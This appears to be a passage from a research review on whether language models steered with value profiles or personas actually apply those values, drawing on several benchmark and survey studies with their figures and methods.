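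A model can also learn a surface feature in place of a value from the start. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests this by showing models a user's past choices between two AI assistants. In one set of choices, the user always prefers an assistant that avoids harm and adapts to its users over one that corrects past errors and never changes its methods. These choices are equally consistent with a user who cares about avoiding harm and one who just likes adaptable software. The model must then predict whether the user would choose an assistant that avoids harm but never changes its methods or one that corrects past errors but adapts to its users.

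The values included tradition, justice and keeping promises, and the surface features included formal or informal language. Nine models from the Gemini 2.0, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 families made about 105,000 predictions. They followed the value in 30% of them and the surface feature in the other 70%. Every model followed the value less than half the time. Showing a model 5, 20 or 40 past choices made almost no difference. Telling the models to follow the underlying value raised the rate to 33%, while asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%. The models followed tradition more often than any other value, at 51%.

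This result is weaker than it looks because the past choices fit both explanations, so a model that follows the surface feature is still consistent with everything it was shown. The researchers acknowledge that the value is not always the right basis for a prediction. When they checked their material with people, participants predicted the intended choice 91% of the time, but they already knew which value the user preferred, so the check doesn't show how well people would do at the models' task.

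Models also did well when the researchers told them which values the options expressed. They therefore seem to have trouble inferring a value from examples, which matters more for a developer who steers with sample answers than for one who names the value. If all the samples for a tradition-first profile are in formal English, the model may pick up the formality. It would then favour formal answers in every test, as consistently as it would apply a value.

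### Does it fit the profile, or people who hold it?

For the second test, the tester should write down what the profile implies before seeing any answers, because almost any pattern can seem reasonable afterwards. Rozen and colleagues had such a prediction from Schwartz's circle, a model of which values should rise and fall together. No theory is equally precise about euthanasia law, so a survey of people who rank tradition first is the better standard there. If these people rated legality 0.7 points above morality on average, the 3-point gap in case A would be in the right direction but far too large.

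In a demanding version of this test, Ahn and colleagues asked whether a model given a person's records can predict how that person will deviate from the average on each question. The records covered demographics, personality, economic preferences and other survey answers, but not the person's answers to the test questions. People's own earlier answers to the same questions captured 58% of the stable, question-specific part of their deviations, while GPT-4.1-mini's predictions captured about 10%.

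The model captured roughly a quarter of the stable, question-specific part on ten questions about support for policies, but less than 1% on the 29 questions outside that task, although people's deviations were about as stable on both sets. In four datasets, the researchers also compared models with a method that simply predicts the average answer of other people. The average was closer to people's real answers every time, by 1 to 3 points out of 100.

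These models' answers varied from question to question mostly as people's answers do in general, and only slightly as the particular person's do. That counts against assuming that a steered model's variation expresses its profile. However, predicting one individual is harder than matching people who share a value, and the records did not amount to a value profile. Bang and colleagues compared simulated groups with real ones and found that the models greatly overstated the link between opinions and party. A comparison with people chosen for their values, using reworded questions as well, has been proposed but not carried out.

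Matching a group's average doesn't rule out a stereotype either. Orthodox Christians may value tradition more than non-religious people do, and a model could match their average by giving every Orthodox persona the same high score. The tester should check whether the model's answers vary within the group as much as real people's answers do.

### Do departures point back to the default?

If the default returns when the cues change, errors should have a direction. Let $t$ be the rating that the profile calls for, $d$ the default rating and $s$ the steered rating. The pull towards the default is then

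$$\frac{t - s}{t - d}$$

A pull of 0 means the model follows the profile, and 1 means it gives its default answer. If the profile calls for 2 on legality, the default is 6, and the steered model answers 5, the pull is 0.75.

Random answers can look like a return to the default, since they average 4 on this scale and 4 lies between 2 and 6. Some questions should therefore have a default more extreme than the profile's answer. If the profile's answer is 5 and the default is 7, returning to the default raises the average rating, while answering randomly lowers it. The test also needs questions that the profile clearly answers, because on other questions a model has no better basis for its answer than its default.

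An early attempt to find such a pull used models from 2024 or before. Lee and colleagues gave seven of them, from the Claude 3, GPT and Llama 3 families, 200 random personas described by traits such as age, religion, occupation and country. The models answered two questionnaires about values on a six-point scale. On average, about 60% of the answers to a question fell on one option whichever persona the model was playing. The researchers call this stability inertia and measure it as

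$$I = 1 - \frac{H}{\log_2 6}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the answers in bits. Inertia is 1 if every persona picks the same option and 0 if the answers are spread evenly over all six. The next table gives the results for five moral concerns. The last column compares the answers with and without personas, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

| Moral concern | Inertia | Answers in the two most common options | Divergence from answers without a persona |
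|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.50 | 91% | 0.29 |
| Avoiding harm | 0.46 | 89% | 0.29 |
| Loyalty to one's group | 0.20 | 68% | 0.47 |
| Authority | 0.19 | 66% | 0.48 |
| Purity | 0.17 | 62% | 0.43 |

A model that spread its answers evenly over about 2.6 options would have an inertia of 0.46, and one that spread them evenly over about 4.5 options would have an inertia of 0.17. Personas therefore changed answers about authority and purity much more than answers about harm and fairness.

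The personas did not state any values, so this does not yet show models being pulled away from a value profile. One of the statements about harm is that hurting a defenceless animal is terrible, and a Catholic nurse and a Buddhist farmer may both agree with it. Judging how much the answers should have varied would require comparing the models with people. Lee and colleagues consider inertia on harm and fairness probably desirable and are more concerned about values that differ between cultures, such as tradition and authority. They also found that the models ranked values in nearly the same order with and without personas (correlations of 0.90 to 0.98). But averaging over 200 varied personas cancels out many of their differences, so the order could stay the same even if each persona's answers departed from the default.

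Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, compared how models act with and without a persona, one decision at a time. They turned 40 books and scripts into simulated worlds, stopped each story partway through and let one of six models play all the main characters from there. Each character had a detailed persona with traits, relationships, private knowledge and goals. At 3,846 decisions, they removed the persona, kept the facts of the situation and recorded what the same model would do. A judge model sorted the actions into five levels, with giving way at one end and crossing a line by force, threat or deception at the other.

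On about three in four decisions, the default action was already within the range the persona allowed, so these decisions can't show whether steering worked. The persona changed the level of action on fewer than one in five decisions. On about one in six decisions, the default was to hold back but the persona called for pressing on.

The personas were still present during the stories. When the researchers interviewed the characters partway through, their average scores for knowledge, relationships and traits were between 87 and 96 out of 100. But a character's interview score did not predict how much its persona affected its choices. A questionnaire alone could therefore miss an effect that appears only in the character's choices.

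Even so, the default did not always override the persona. Characters played by five of the six models crossed a line about four times in five when their persona called for it. The comparison may also make the default look closer to the persona than it is, because the model without a persona could still see how the character had behaved earlier in the story. And a tendency to hold back in how a character behaves may not carry over to opinions on euthanasia.

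Long conversations are another test. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reports that sarcastic and cold personas moved closer to each model's default tone over 100 turns, and more so on high-stakes subjects. Kovač and colleagues' characters drifted towards a shared set of values in long chats. Kim and colleagues measured a drift towards neutral answers, which is a return to the default only where the default is neutral. No study has yet measured how far steered values move back towards the default when a question's wording, topic or language changes.

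### Does a fuller profile remove them?

"Put tradition first" doesn't specify whether the law should enforce tradition, so a model that accepts legal euthanasia may have filled a gap in the profile. To test this, the tester can add a relevant fact, such as that the person thinks the law should follow their church's teaching. In case A, the legality ratings of 5, 5 and 6 should then fall, while the morality ratings should stay at 2, 2 and 3. If the legality ratings don't fall, the gap was not the reason for the answer. The added fact shouldn't state the person's view on euthanasia law, because the model could then repeat that view without applying the person's values. The test would also need a control that adds irrelevant details of the same length.

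Researchers have tested more detailed profiles, but not details chosen to change one answer and leave another unchanged. In one of Ahn and colleagues' datasets, GPT-4.1's predictions explained 0.1% of the variance in people's deviations with an empty persona, 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with the full survey record. More detail helped, but most of the stable differences between people remained unexplained.

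Missing information can't be the whole reason. A simple statistical model given the same records explained 9.0%. It had an advantage because it learned from other participants' answers to the test questions, but its score shows that the records contained more information than GPT-4.1 used. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on people's answers didn't make it fit individuals better. The spread of its answers rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the model captured less than half as much of the question-specific part as before.

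The models likewise stayed cautious when Zhang and colleagues gave them detailed personas, although the study did not compare short and long versions. Lee and colleagues leave open whether longer descriptions would overcome the inertia they measured. Bang and colleagues did improve their simulated public by stating where each persona disagreed with its party, but this did not help on issues that the prompt left out. A fuller profile thus works best when it covers the question being asked, which fits the first reading better than the second.

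### When should the answer change?

These tests can show why a model's answers differ, but not whether anyone wants them to. Medicine has a similar dispute. In *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States whether medical answers should rest on current science whatever the language of the question, or reflect the approaches to illness and healing that prevail in that language's culture.

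At least 75% of the anthropologists in each country chose adaptation. Medical professionals were divided, with 65% choosing consistency in Germany, 53% in Spain and 43% in the United States. Language technology researchers were also divided, with an average of 61% choosing consistency. Of the six medical and technology groups, only the German medical professionals differed significantly from an even split.

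Having models play these professionals can't answer this question. Eleven open models chose consistency 84% of the time when playing medical professionals and 80% when playing technology researchers. They favoured consistency less when asked in German than in English, although real German medical professionals favoured it most. The models' answers varied systematically with language, but in the opposite direction from people's, so this variation would fail a comparison with the people it is meant to represent.

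The survey is only a rough guide to what users want from a steered model, because it reduced the question to two positions, covered three wealthy countries and asked professionals instead of patients. The results don't show whether respondents were thinking of the medical content of an answer, how it is communicated, or both. Medicine also differs from values because it has a shared body of evidence on questions such as how a drug works, while no comparable evidence can show whether euthanasia is acceptable. Values are easier in other ways, because a user who has described their own values has given the model a better guide than the language they write in, which the survey treated as a sign of culture.

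Bui and colleagues suggest that some medical answers should be the same everywhere, such as how a drug works, while others may vary, such as when to screen for a disease. A value profile could make a similar division. If a devout Catholic wants help with a decision about a dying parent, the assistant should give the same moral judgement in German and in Spanish. Its account of what a hospital is allowed to do should depend on the country, not the language. Bui and colleagues found no study that tested which approach leaves patients better off, and their survey measured professionals' opinions, not outcomes for users.
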